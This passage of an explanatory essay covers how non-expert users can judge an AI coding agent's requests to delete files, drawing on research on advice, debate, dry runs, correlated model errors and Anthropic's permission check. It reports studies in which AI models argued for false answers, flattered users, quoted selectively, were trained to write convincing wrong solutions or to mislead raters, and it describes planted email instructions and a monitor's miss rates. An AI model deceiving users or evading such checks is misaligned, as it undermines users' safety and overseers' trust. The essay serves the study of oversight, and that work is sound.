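Most judge-advisor research depends on a first estimate, because the weight of advice cannot be calculated without one. Yaniv et al. (2012) describe the failure to make full use of other people's opinions as a problem for judges who already hold an opinion. A novice may instead rely on advice too much, because with no opinion of their own to weigh against it, they can only accept it or find some other reason to refuse. The finding that people give advice too little weight therefore does not show that a bookkeeper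 will be too cautious.

Feedback is the other large difference. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants learned the correct answer after every practice prediction, so they could compare their accuracy with the model's. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* gives the example of a washing machine that keeps underestimating how long a cycle will take. Its owner soon learns to discount the forecast, because anyone can see when the wash ends. A chatbot's reliability is much harder to measure in daily use. So is the reliability of an agent's deletions, though not of its repairs.

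Suppose one agent destroys something important once in 1,000 actions and another once in 200, and a user tries each for 100 actions. If the user notices every loss immediately, there is a 55% chance that neither agent causes one, so the trial gives no reason to prefer the better agent. There is also about a 6% chance that only the better agent causes a loss. If the user notices just one loss in ten, the chance of noticing no losses from either agent rises to 94%.

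Yaniv and Kleinberger found that people form an opinion of an adviser quickly, and that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain. Frequent feedback gives a good adviser a chance to recover from an early mistake. But when users see almost no errors, a single one could determine which agent they use. With the agents in this example, it would sometimes lead them to abandon the better one.

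### An experiment that varied the agent's quality

The experiments so far mostly changed how advice looked, not its quality. To learn whether novices' reliance follows quality, researchers would need to vary appearance and quality separately. They could recruit people who do not work in software, have each build up a folder of files over several days, and pay them a bonus for every important file that survives. An agent would then propose 50 deletions, of which five would be wrong for some participants and one for others. Half of each group would get plain explanations and half polished ones.

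The researchers would also vary when participants learned what each deletion had removed, telling some immediately, some a week later and some only at the end. That would make 12 groups. With 100 people in each, a group with the better agent would see about 100 wrong proposals in total, enough to estimate the share it rejected to within about ten percentage points.

If people followed the polished agent more often regardless of its error rate, a company could win users' trust without making the agent safer. If people told good agents from bad ones only after immediate feedback, it would help to show users a list of deleted files after every task, while they still remember what was there.

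Participants might also learn which agent is worse, as Goldman hoped novices could, and refuse its proposals more often without getting any better at telling the good ones from the bad.

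## Whether questions, explanations and practice can make a user a better judge

A user who cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one might learn to. Goldman asked what novices can do while they remain novices, and set aside people who study a field until they can judge for themselves. Few people would take a course to settle one question, but an agent will explain Git at any time, almost for free, so the bookkeeper can start learning while the permission prompt is still on the screen.

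The bookkeeper may not need to learn much to judge whether `git clean -fdx` is safe to run in this folder. Three facts are enough: the command deletes files, the invoices are among them, and Git has no copy of the invoices. Someone could learn these in five minutes without knowing how to repair the program. But the bookkeeper would have to learn a good deal of the field to judge whatever the agent proposes next month.

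### Talking about a field without practising it

In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans describe a level of knowledge between the novice's and the practitioner's. They call it interactional expertise, the ability to talk competently about a field without being able to practise it. Collins had spent decades among physicists who search for gravitational waves, and tested the idea on himself. He and a physicist each wrote answers to the same seven questions about the field, and nine specialists tried to pick out the physicist. Seven could not tell, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

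A bookkeeper with this kind of expertise in software could not write the repair, but they could follow a programmer's argument for deleting the leftovers and notice if the programmer didn't address what else would be deleted. That would be enough to judge most permission prompts.

Interactional expertise takes a long time to acquire. Collins and Evans think it comes from immersion in conversation with people who do the work. They think even reading the research papers is no substitute, because readers can't tell from a paper which claims specialists take seriously. Talking with an agent is closer to immersion than reading is, but the agent learned much of what it knows from text. Someone who has worked beside programmers for years may well have interactional expertise, but a user who lacks it can't acquire it in the time it takes to answer an agent's prompt.

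### Questions that give the user something to look at

In a few minutes, the bookkeeper can instead ask for something that they already know how to check. Goldman's eclipse forecast was esoteric until the day of the eclipse, when anyone in the street could look up. A good question can have the same effect without the wait:

| The agent's claim | What the bookkeeper can ask for | What the bookkeeper can then see |
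|---|---|---|
| "The command only removes clutter." | A list of what it would remove | Whether anything on the list matters |
| "The invoices are safe because Git keeps a history." | A fresh copy of the project, made from Git's history in an empty folder | Whether the copy contains any invoices |
| "Leftovers from earlier runs are causing the fault." | A trial on a copy, with the leftovers moved elsewhere | Whether the report works |

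The list is the easiest to get, because `git clean -fdx` has a dry run, `git clean -ndx`. In the bookkeeper's folder it might print:

```
Would remove __pycache__/
Would remove invoices/
Would remove passwords.txt
```

The bookkeeper may not know that `__pycache__` is a folder that Python can rebuild. But the other two lines are in plain English, and either is reason enough to refuse. Reading Git's own output is safer than relying on the agent's summary, which could leave a line out.

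Dry runs have limits, even in this simple case. Git lists a wholly untracked folder as one line, without naming the files inside. If the former colleague had called the invoice folder `data_in`, the bookkeeper would have to open it to find out what was there. Other dry runs list thousands of files with meaningless names, and nobody will read those lists to the end. The list also won't include any file added between the dry run and the real command.

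A dry run also shows only the effects that the program's author decided to list. Python has no general option for listing what a script such as `setup.py` will do before it runs, and there is no dry run for deleting files with `rm` or for most payments. The `-n` option means different things in different commands. `git clean -n` does a dry run, but `git commit -n` makes a real commit and skips checks that the project may have set up.

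When a command has no dry run, the bookkeeper can ask the agent to try it on a copy of the folder. This shows which files the command would delete without losing the originals, but the command can still send real emails to customers.

### What questioning can prove

Computer scientists have worked out how someone with little ability can check the claims of someone with far more. In an interactive proof, a verifier questions a prover and accepts the claim only if the answers pass a test. In a common illustration, a colour-blind person has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to them. A friend says the balls are different colours. The colour-blind person hides the balls behind their back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the friend whether they were swapped.

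If the balls differ in colour, the friend gets every answer right. If they are the same colour, the friend can only guess, with a 1 in 2 chance of being right each time. The chance that a bluffer passes ten rounds is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, and the chance of passing twenty is below one in a million. The colour-blind person can become almost certain that the balls differ without seeing the difference, and it does not matter how persuasive the friend is.

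In an interactive proof, a verifier tests a claim by questioning a prover. The test is complete if a true claim passes when the prover is honest, and sound if a false claim almost never passes, whatever the prover does. In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs can establish some claims far too difficult for the verifier to work out alone. A test like this for the claim "this action is safe" would be very useful.

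The test with the balls works because the claim has an exact meaning and the colour-blind person, who tossed the coin, already knows the answer to each question. Whether an agent's action is safe depends on which files matter to the business, and nobody has fully defined that for the agent. The bookkeeper does not know whether the invoices will survive, so they cannot tell whether the agent's reply is right. Repeating the question does not help either, because an agent that has mistaken the invoices for clutter can give the same wrong answer ten times, whereas each new coin toss gives a bluffer another chance to fail.

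The bookkeeper can still use part of the method. They could choose ten items in a copy of the folder, ask the agent which would survive the command, then run it on the copy and compare. But a coin flip doesn't decide what the command deletes, so guessing may succeed more often. If each item has a 90% chance of deletion, an agent that always answers "deleted" will get all ten right about 35% of the time. Even an agent that passes without guessing has shown only that it can predict deletions, so the bookkeeper would still have to judge whether the business can do without the deleted items.

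### Questioning a single adviser

A user who cannot check an agent's answers can still question it and look for weaknesses. Researchers study this in experiments where one adviser argues for an answer and a judge, who cannot work out the answer alone, asks questions before deciding.

Early AI advisers were often easy to catch when they argued for a wrong answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges chose the wrong answer only 13% of the time when an AI argued for it, perhaps because the AI lied so badly, but 40% of the time when a human did. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) found that advisers could quote selectively from a text and avoid the passages that would prove them wrong. Judges asked for those passages but often failed to get them, and they chose the wrong answer in 22% of these sessions.

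Questioning a much stronger adviser seems to do very little to improve people's judgment. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true or a false statement about an unfamiliar technology. People were right 51% of the time before the session and 49% after it, although they did improve when two AIs argued against each other.

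An adviser that is wrong half the time is a poor model of an agent that is usually right. For a more realistic test, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told 192 people that the model was usually but not always correct. Each person answered four questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's own answer was right on three of the four. The researchers also taught participants how to cross-examine the model, for example by asking for specific facts first, or by putting each possible answer to it in its own new conversation.

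Participants spent about seven minutes on each question. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting all the model's answers. They correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, but lost more by rejecting roughly 100 of its correct answers.

In 20 of the 72 successes, the model simply gave the right answer when the participant asked, so the questioning contributed little. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the answer from several replies, or did both. Cross-examination can therefore work for a novice, but it worked in only about a fifth of the cases where the model had been wrong. The model was from 2023, and a newer one might contradict itself less often.

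Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment that had seemed to show people and a model doing better together than either did alone. On its factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. Participants may have done well by answering what they already knew and accepting the model's answers on the rest. The bookkeeper could do the same by deciding what happens to the invoices and leaving Git to the agent, but this relies on what the bookkeeper already knows and adds nothing to it.

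### When the user finds out who was right

Feedback greatly affects how people treat an adviser. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had undergraduates answer 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with an AI model. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for and allowed it to state falsehoods. The model was either right in all of the first four discussions or wrong in all four.

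In the largest of the experiments to vary feedback, with 420 people, the fifth question was one that the participant had answered correctly and with great confidence (95% on average). The model always argued that they were wrong. Some participants had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint that named its answer. The table shows how many gave up their correct answer:

| | Model had been right four times | Model had been wrong four times |
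|---|---|---|
| Conversation, correct answers revealed | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no answers revealed | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, correct answers revealed | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no answers revealed | 19% | 16% |

People who learned the correct answer after each conversation stopped trusting a bad adviser. Even after four conversations, those who did not learn it followed the bad adviser about as often as the good one. The gap between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance.

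Feedback also made people more vulnerable to a good adviser's first mistake. Of those who had seen the model proved right four times, two-thirds followed its wrong advice and gave up an answer they had been almost sure of. A bookkeeper who has watched an agent make many successful repairs is in a similar position when it first proposes to delete something important.

Conversation was more persuasive than the bare hint, at 42% against 17% overall. A conversation lets people ask questions, but it also gives the adviser more chances to explain away their doubts. Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely linked with success.

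Two earlier experiments had more encouraging results. Each participant's first conversation was about a question they had felt sure of. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time if it was right and 57% if it was wrong. On questions where people had little confidence, being right gave the model no advantage. What people already know seems to help them recognise a bad argument, so the bookkeeper should do better in a conversation about invoices than in one about Git.

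Unlike the AI in these conversations, most agents that ask for permission have no instruction to defend a false answer, although planted text could give them one. The students spent an average of 1.2 minutes on each conversation in the first experiment, and they were not allowed to look anything up, whereas the bookkeeper can open the folder. The experiments are therefore good evidence against relying on conversation alone, but they provide little evidence about questions that lead to a dry run.

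Merely having an AI model to ask can make people less willing to admit ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) used six difficult questions about films, chosen partly because the model was likely to invent answers to them. Participants could decline any question, but those who could consult the model were less willing to do so, even when its advice was wrong and they had a financial reason to be accurate. Users who don't know whether an action is safe have a good reason to refuse permission for now, but a fluent explanation may make them less willing to admit that they don't know.

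### Explanations made for checking, and explanations made to please

Questioning would work better if the answers were easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model to write such answers, using an idea from interactive proofs.

Researchers began with school mathematics problems whose answers they knew. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People given 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate.

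The researchers then added a much smaller model as a checker. They rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that convinced the checker. When they told the larger model to be "sneaky", they instead rewarded it for wrong solutions that convinced the checker. Between rounds, they retrained the checker on both kinds of solution. Over the rounds, people found the honest solutions quicker to check and judged them more accurately. The final model's solutions were as easy to check as the original model's, and it solved many more problems. However, it solved fewer than the model trained only to be correct, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

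The sneaky solutions also became subtler. Early ones contained obvious blunders, while later ones might contain only a single mistake in turning a sentence into an equation. People caught fewer of them as training went on, though this result comes from a pilot with design flaws. An explanation that looks easy to check can therefore still be wrong, so the reader has to check it.

This method needs problems with known answers. A company could build practice folders in which it knows which files matter, and reward an agent for accounts of its commands that a simple checker can verify. Doing the same for every real business would be harder. Kirchner and colleagues also suggest that a model could keep its working separate from its proof. An agent could then reason in any way, as long as it gave the bookkeeper a short account they could check.

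Training can also make a model more convincing without making it more correct. Companies often train models on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. If people give high ratings to answers that merely look right, the model may learn to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this on questions about long passages and on programming problems:

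| Task | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, rewards based on judgments of similar answers | 41% | 65% |
| Questions, rewards based on general chatbot ratings | 47% | 70% |
| Programs | 30% | 48% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Students with Python experience judged the programs and had ten minutes for each, during which they could write and run their own tests. After training, faulty programs often passed every test the students wrote. The code was also harder to read, so the students relied more on those tests. On the reading questions, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often.

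Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with how the researchers had trained these models. The software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions no longer had an answer in the text. The program that assigned rewards was never given the passage. Under these conditions, a model could learn to sound right but not to be right. When the critics fixed these faults in one of the three set-ups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading pattern disappeared.

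The critics did not repeat the tests with people, and they accept that training on human approval can reward misleading answers. Their work casts doubt on how often ordinary training has this effect, but not on the finding that judges approved far more wrong answers once a model had learned to be persuasive, even when the judges could run their own tests.

### People who cannot read the code

Many people with no training in programming now ask AI models to write small programs for them, and their experience gives some idea of how novices check technical work. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novice programmers and 54 professionals who write software this way. All three groups held similar views. They considered the code useful for a quick prototype but often flawed, and thought it could look right despite deeper problems.

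About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only respondents who said they never did were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to give up on fixing an error because they could not understand the code, or to ask the AI model to try again. Knowing that AI-written code can be wrong did not enable them to find the errors. The survey relied on self-reports and did not test whether anyone could spot a fault.

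One result suggests that practice matters more than job title. The differences between the groups disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much people used these tools and how much they programmed without them. People who programmed more without the tools checked AI-written code more often. It is hard to tell whether programming made them more careful, since careful people may also like to write code themselves.

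Running a program reveals only some of its faults. Kahn and Hastings asked three chatbots for programs an office worker might want, such as one that emails everyone on a list. They then had Claude Code review all nine programs for security flaws, and it reported flaws in every one. One type of flaw it found could, in an email program, let anyone who can edit the list add hidden recipients. The emails would still arrive, so the person who asked for the program would see nothing wrong.

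The count of 45 flaws in nine programs means little, because the researchers asked for no more than five per program and received exactly that maximum. The list includes minor items such as unused code, and nobody tried to exploit the flaws. But the request was two short sentences that any office worker could have typed. A novice can therefore at least uncover hidden effects by asking about them, although deciding which of the five flaws matter is harder.

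Even experts often fail to ask about security. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers and watched them program with an AI model. None of those they watched mentioned security in their first request, including people who had just explained the relevant dangers in the interview. Some developers habitually asked the model, once the program worked, whether any security concerns remained. This helped when they remembered to do it, and people who can't read code can ask the same question.

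### Learning and losing skill

Someone who uses an agent every day might gradually learn enough to judge its commands, but that seems to depend on how they use it.

Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, gave nearly a thousand secondary-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot scored 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm, but it did not make students better at mathematics than those without a chatbot.

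Shen and Tamkin (2026) found something similar among programmers in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 people to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and let half use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, those with the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding faults. Users who asked the assistant to explain ideas did much better than those who handed the work over to it. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

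A bookkeeper who delegates repairs to an agent is using it in the way that taught people least. That may be sensible, because the bookkeeper wants a working report, not to become a programmer. But even after a hundred successful repairs, they would be little better at judging the next command than when they started.

Experts can lose skill as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun to use AI to find growths. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth of a particular kind in 28% of patients before the centres adopted it and in 22% afterwards. The study did not assign patients at random, so other changes could explain part of the fall. If programmers lose skill in the same way, the colleague the bookkeeper asks for help may also become a weaker judge.

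### More cautious or more accurate

Training people to question AI can change their habits without improving their judgment. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had attended a workshop were about 16 percentage points less likely than those who had not to accept a prompt that the researchers suggested for an AI model, and they asked more follow-up questions after vague prompts. Both groups judged the model's answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and this difference was larger among those who had attended. The workshop may have made them better with specific prompts or worse with vague ones, so the result does not establish that it made them better judges overall. Similarly, some people in HAT-Lab promised to be more careful after noticing an attack, but this does not establish that their judgment improved.

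Recchia and colleagues found the same split when they showed some participants arguments for both possible answers before the questioning began. These participants moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when that answer was wrong. But their overall accuracy was not reliably better, and the probabilities they gave for their final answers were further from the truth.

Whether extra caution is worth having depends on how common danger is. Across that whole experiment, people rejected about 38% of the model's wrong answers and 18% of its right ones. Suppose the bookkeeper did equally well by questioning an agent about its commands, and that a lost folder wastes 100 hours and a needless refusal one hour, as assumed earlier. The table compares this with allowing everything, for 10,000 commands:

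| Dangerous commands | Hours saved by questioning | Hours wasted on needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | About 94,000 | About 1,400 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 380 | About 1,800 |

The two columns balance when about 1 command in 200 is dangerous, before counting the time the questions take. Questioning an agent about every command therefore makes little sense, but it makes much more sense when the agent is about to delete, send or pay for something.

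A dry run can work better than cross-examination because it gives the bookkeeper a reason to allow safe commands as well as to refuse dangerous ones. The bookkeeper refuses if the dry run's list includes `invoices/`, but can let the command run if the list contains only last month's report, which the program can produce again.

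## Whether a second opinion adds evidence

When a command has no dry run, or the dry run prints a list the bookkeeper can't understand, the bookkeeper can paste the command, such as `git clean -fdx`, into another chatbot or phone a programmer. Having two reviewers call the command safe seems better than having one, but how much better depends on whether the second would have objected if the first had been wrong.

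### Goldman's formula

Goldman calculated what an agreeing expert adds with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Evidence supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false, and the ratio of those two probabilities measures its strength. When reviewers X and Y both call a command safe, the ratio is:

[P(X says "safe" | safe) / P(X says "safe" | dangerous)] × [P(Y agrees | X is right) / P(Y agrees | X is wrong)]

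P stands for probability, and the bar means "given that". The left-hand bracket is the evidence from X alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds. If Y blindly follows X, Y agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the right-hand bracket is 1 ÷ 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence.

A follower who agrees with X only 80% or 40% of the time still adds no evidence if they are just as likely to agree when X is wrong as when X is right. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

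Suppose 2% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and a reviewer approves 95% of the safe ones and 20% of the dangerous ones. Out of 100,000 commands, the reviewer approves 93,100 safe ones and 400 dangerous ones. The risk that an approved command is dangerous is therefore 400 in 93,500, or 0.43%, compared with 2% before the review.

Suppose a second reviewer with the same error rates checks the approved commands. If the two reviewers are conditionally independent, meaning that their verdicts are related only through whether a command is actually safe, the second approves 88,445 of the safe commands and 80 of the dangerous ones. The risk that an approved command is dangerous falls from 0.43% to 0.09%. If the second reviewer just repeats the first one's verdicts, all 400 dangerous commands are approved again and the risk stays at 0.43%.

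A second expert's opinion adds some evidence even if it is only partly independent of the first's. According to Goldman, the second expert can achieve this by reaching a verdict separately, as a second eyewitness does, or by studying the first expert's reasons, looking for flaws the first never considered, and finding none.

The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that novices could assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because two people in the same field have often learned from the same third person. Similarly, the makers of AI models train them on much of the same public text.

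### Coady's reply

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not true in general. He argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples of gurus and rumours are unconvincing.

A follower can add evidence by choosing well whom to follow. Suppose the bookkeeper's former colleague knows nothing about this command and just passes on a programmer's verdict. Half of all programmers are careful and call 10% of dangerous commands safe, while the other half call 30% of them safe. The colleague has worked with many programmers and repeats only what careful ones say. The bookkeeper can then infer from the colleague's agreement that this programmer is careful, which cuts the risk in the example from 0.43% to 0.21%.

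Goldman could answer that this colleague passes his test. Wrong verdicts are more likely than right ones to come from a careless programmer, so the colleague agrees with right verdicts more often. The case still shows that someone can add evidence without having examined the command.

Coady also finds some truth in Goldman's principle and uses economists' work on information cascades to explain it. In a cascade, people copy those who decided before them and ignore what they know themselves, so agreement among many people may rest on a few early opinions. Coady ends with a qualified defence of treating the number of people who agree as evidence. The number of people who recommend an agent gives the bookkeeper some evidence, but less if most of them chose it because it was already popular.

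### How often AI models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

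A reviewer can be wrong about a dangerous command only by calling it safe, so the 60% figure does not apply directly to a safety verdict. The bookkeeper needs to know how often one model calls a dangerous command safe when another has already made that mistake.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what would be expected by chance given their accuracy. The overlap grew as models became more capable. The study also had models grade other models' answers, and they gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after accounting for accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore be more lenient towards an agent built on a similar model.

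Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated what a whole panel is worth. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. A standard formula converts the number of judges, k, and the average correlation between their errors, r, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

independent votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

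The correlation between judges' errors is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. For these nine judges it was 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, two judges would be worth 1.4. All nine were wrong about 51 of the pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

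Many of those sentence pairs were ambiguous, and people disagreed about them too. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on a clearer task, choosing the better of two answers, which it got right 93% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

How often models all fail on the same question depends on the subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that about 5% of the problems in a mathematics test were missed by every model, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of the 52 models that attempted it. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for judging whether ordinary users' deletions are safe.

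### A new chat, another company's model or a person

The easiest second opinion to get is from a new chat with the same model. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, then planted five errors in each. Reviews in a new chat scored 29 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. A second review in the original chat scored 22, but a first review there scored 27, which was not reliably worse than the new chat's score.

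Asking in a new chat is better than asking "are you sure?" again, but it may be no better than asking once. Hiding who proposed the command probably helps. Song cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 models often failed to correct errors in their own answers but corrected the same errors when they appeared to come from someone else.

Another company's model may find different errors. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song paired a new-chat review by Claude with a review by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The mixed pair found 57% of the planted errors, compared with 43% for two new-chat reviews by Claude and 52% for two reviews by GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 pair was not reliably worse than the mixed pair, so much of the gain over Claude alone may have come from adding a better reviewer. The scoring software may also have undercounted Claude's findings, because it compared them with Korean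 text and Claude wrote most of its reviews in English.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate these two effects. They show that the share of false claims that two reviewers both accept depends on each reviewer's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation r between their errors:

shared errors = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

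They read the internal activity of 15 models as the models judged true and false claims. With one method, the average correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. The table applies those figures to the earlier example, in which each reviewer calls 20% of dangerous commands safe. It assumes errors on safe commands are equally correlated.

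| Relation between the reviewers' errors | Dangerous commands both call safe | Risk after two "safe" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4.0% | 0.09% |
| Correlation of 0.26 (different families) | 8.2% | 0.18% |
| Correlation of 0.36 (same family) | 9.8% | 0.22% |
| Identical | 20.0% | 0.43% |

On these figures, asking a second model is worthwhile because it roughly halves the risk, but which company made it matters little. Gorbett and colleagues also found little difference in their own data. Two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of the false claims, compared with 8.9% for models from different families, and with a second method of reading the models, the figure for different families was slightly higher. The second reviewer's accuracy matters more. If it called only 10% of dangerous commands safe, both reviewers would call 6.3% of them safe, even at the higher correlation.

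Asking a second model for an opinion is safer than letting it take over the repair. In one case in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a reviewing model replaced a correct part of a program with a new version that failed the tests.

Kohli estimated that a panel of human annotators was worth four to six independent votes, about twice as many as the models. But the study took the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, which favours human judges. People and software can also miss the same dangers. In Anthropic's experiment, the 1,053 testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed.

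The information available to a reviewer probably matters more than whether the reviewer is a person. The bookkeeper can learn from a new chat, a rival model or a programmer on the phone that the x option deletes ignored files. But none of them can determine whether this folder contains invoices unless the bookkeeper tells them or lets them look. The former colleague who wrote the program already knows where it stores the invoices, so they could catch a mistake the others would miss.

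The bookkeeper can give any reviewer some of that advantage by sending the command with a list of the folder's contents. It is best to leave out the agent's explanation and verdict. Song describes an earlier pilot in which a chain of AI reviewers could see one another's conclusions, and the later reviewers merely confirmed the earlier conclusions.

### What people do with a second opinion

A good second opinion helps only if people use it well. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) ran three experiments in which people decided whether a film review was positive or negative. An AI model recommended an answer, and some participants also saw a second opinion.

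In the first experiment, with 428 people, the second opinion came from another person. Participants who always saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong recommendations, but they also rejected more of its right ones. Both effects were larger when the second opinion disagreed with the AI more often. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, but people took longer and felt more confident when they were right.

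In the second experiment, with 516 people, some of the second opinions were labeled as coming from another AI model. The label made little difference, which suggests that people responded to the opinion's content rather than its source.

Lu and colleagues think the main problem was that the second opinion often contradicted the AI when the AI was right. They therefore let people in the third experiment, which had 336 participants, ask for a second opinion when they wanted one. Those who asked accepted fewer wrong recommendations without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Because participants chose whether to ask, those who asked may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not account for.

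Anyone who can read can form a view of a film review, so these participants could settle a disagreement by rereading the review, but rereading would not help the bookkeeper settle an argument about Git. Someone with no view of their own might respond to disagreement by refusing everything or siding with whichever adviser sounds more confident.

### Debates between AI models

Advisers who disagree can also question each other, which gives the user the kind of exchange that Goldman's test of dialectical superiority requires. Early experiments were promising. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, people judged answers to questions about a story they could not read. They were right 84% of the time after two human experts debated, and 74% after questioning one expert. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the debaters were AIs, and people were right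 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after questioning one AI.

The debaters in both experiments could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real. If one debater quoted selectively, the other could produce the missing passage. The judge did not have to rely on either debater's word for what was in the story.

Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models in place of human judges. Debate worked better than a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer. When the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, debate also worked better than letting the judge answer alone. On tasks with no hidden text, such as mathematics and logic, it helped only some of the time.

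Later results, from 2025 and 2026, are also mixed. In experiments by Recchia and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues, seeing arguments on both sides did not reliably make people more accurate. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, a debate between two AIs helped people but not the weaker AI models the researchers tried as judges.

Debate seems most useful when one side can point to something the judge can see. The bookkeeper can check a debater's claim that "the list includes `invoices/`", but not a claim about what caused the fault.

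The bookkeeper can borrow part of the method by asking a second model for the strongest case against the command. A model told to object will produce objections to safe commands too, so by Goldman's formula an objection alone is no evidence of danger. Only the content of the objection counts, because it can show the bookkeeper what to look for, such as unsaved business records that the command may delete.

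### Anthropic's automated check

Claude Code now has a second opinion built in. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes its automated check, which works in two stages. A quick first stage allows actions it classes as safe and passes the rest to a second stage, which reasons before it decides. The check reads the user's messages and the actions the agent has tried, but not their results.

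That design gives the check some independence from the agent. If an email contains planted instructions to forward the user's messages, the agent may follow them, but the check never reads the email. It compares the forwarding with what the user asked for. A separate filter screens incoming text for planted instructions and warns the agent about them.

The same design protects less against an honest mistake about the invoices. The agent might list the folder and mistake the invoices for clutter. The check is not given that list, and the Git report it is given does not include the invoices. The agent and the check may also make similar mistakes because both are Claude models.

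*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and misses 17% of the actions it should stop. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, then at these rates about 1 in 5,900 allowed actions is dangerous, compared with about 1 in 6 blocked ones. Most blocks would be false alarms, but a blocked action would still be about 170 times as likely to be dangerous as an average action.

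Even with a false alarm rate of only 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Gusto, a business software company, found a block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work", but false alarms alone could produce the same figure.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, measured how often the check misses attacks by inserting artificial ones into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. On those unseen attacks, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these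 attacks were harsher than real use, so users should not expect the same miss rate.

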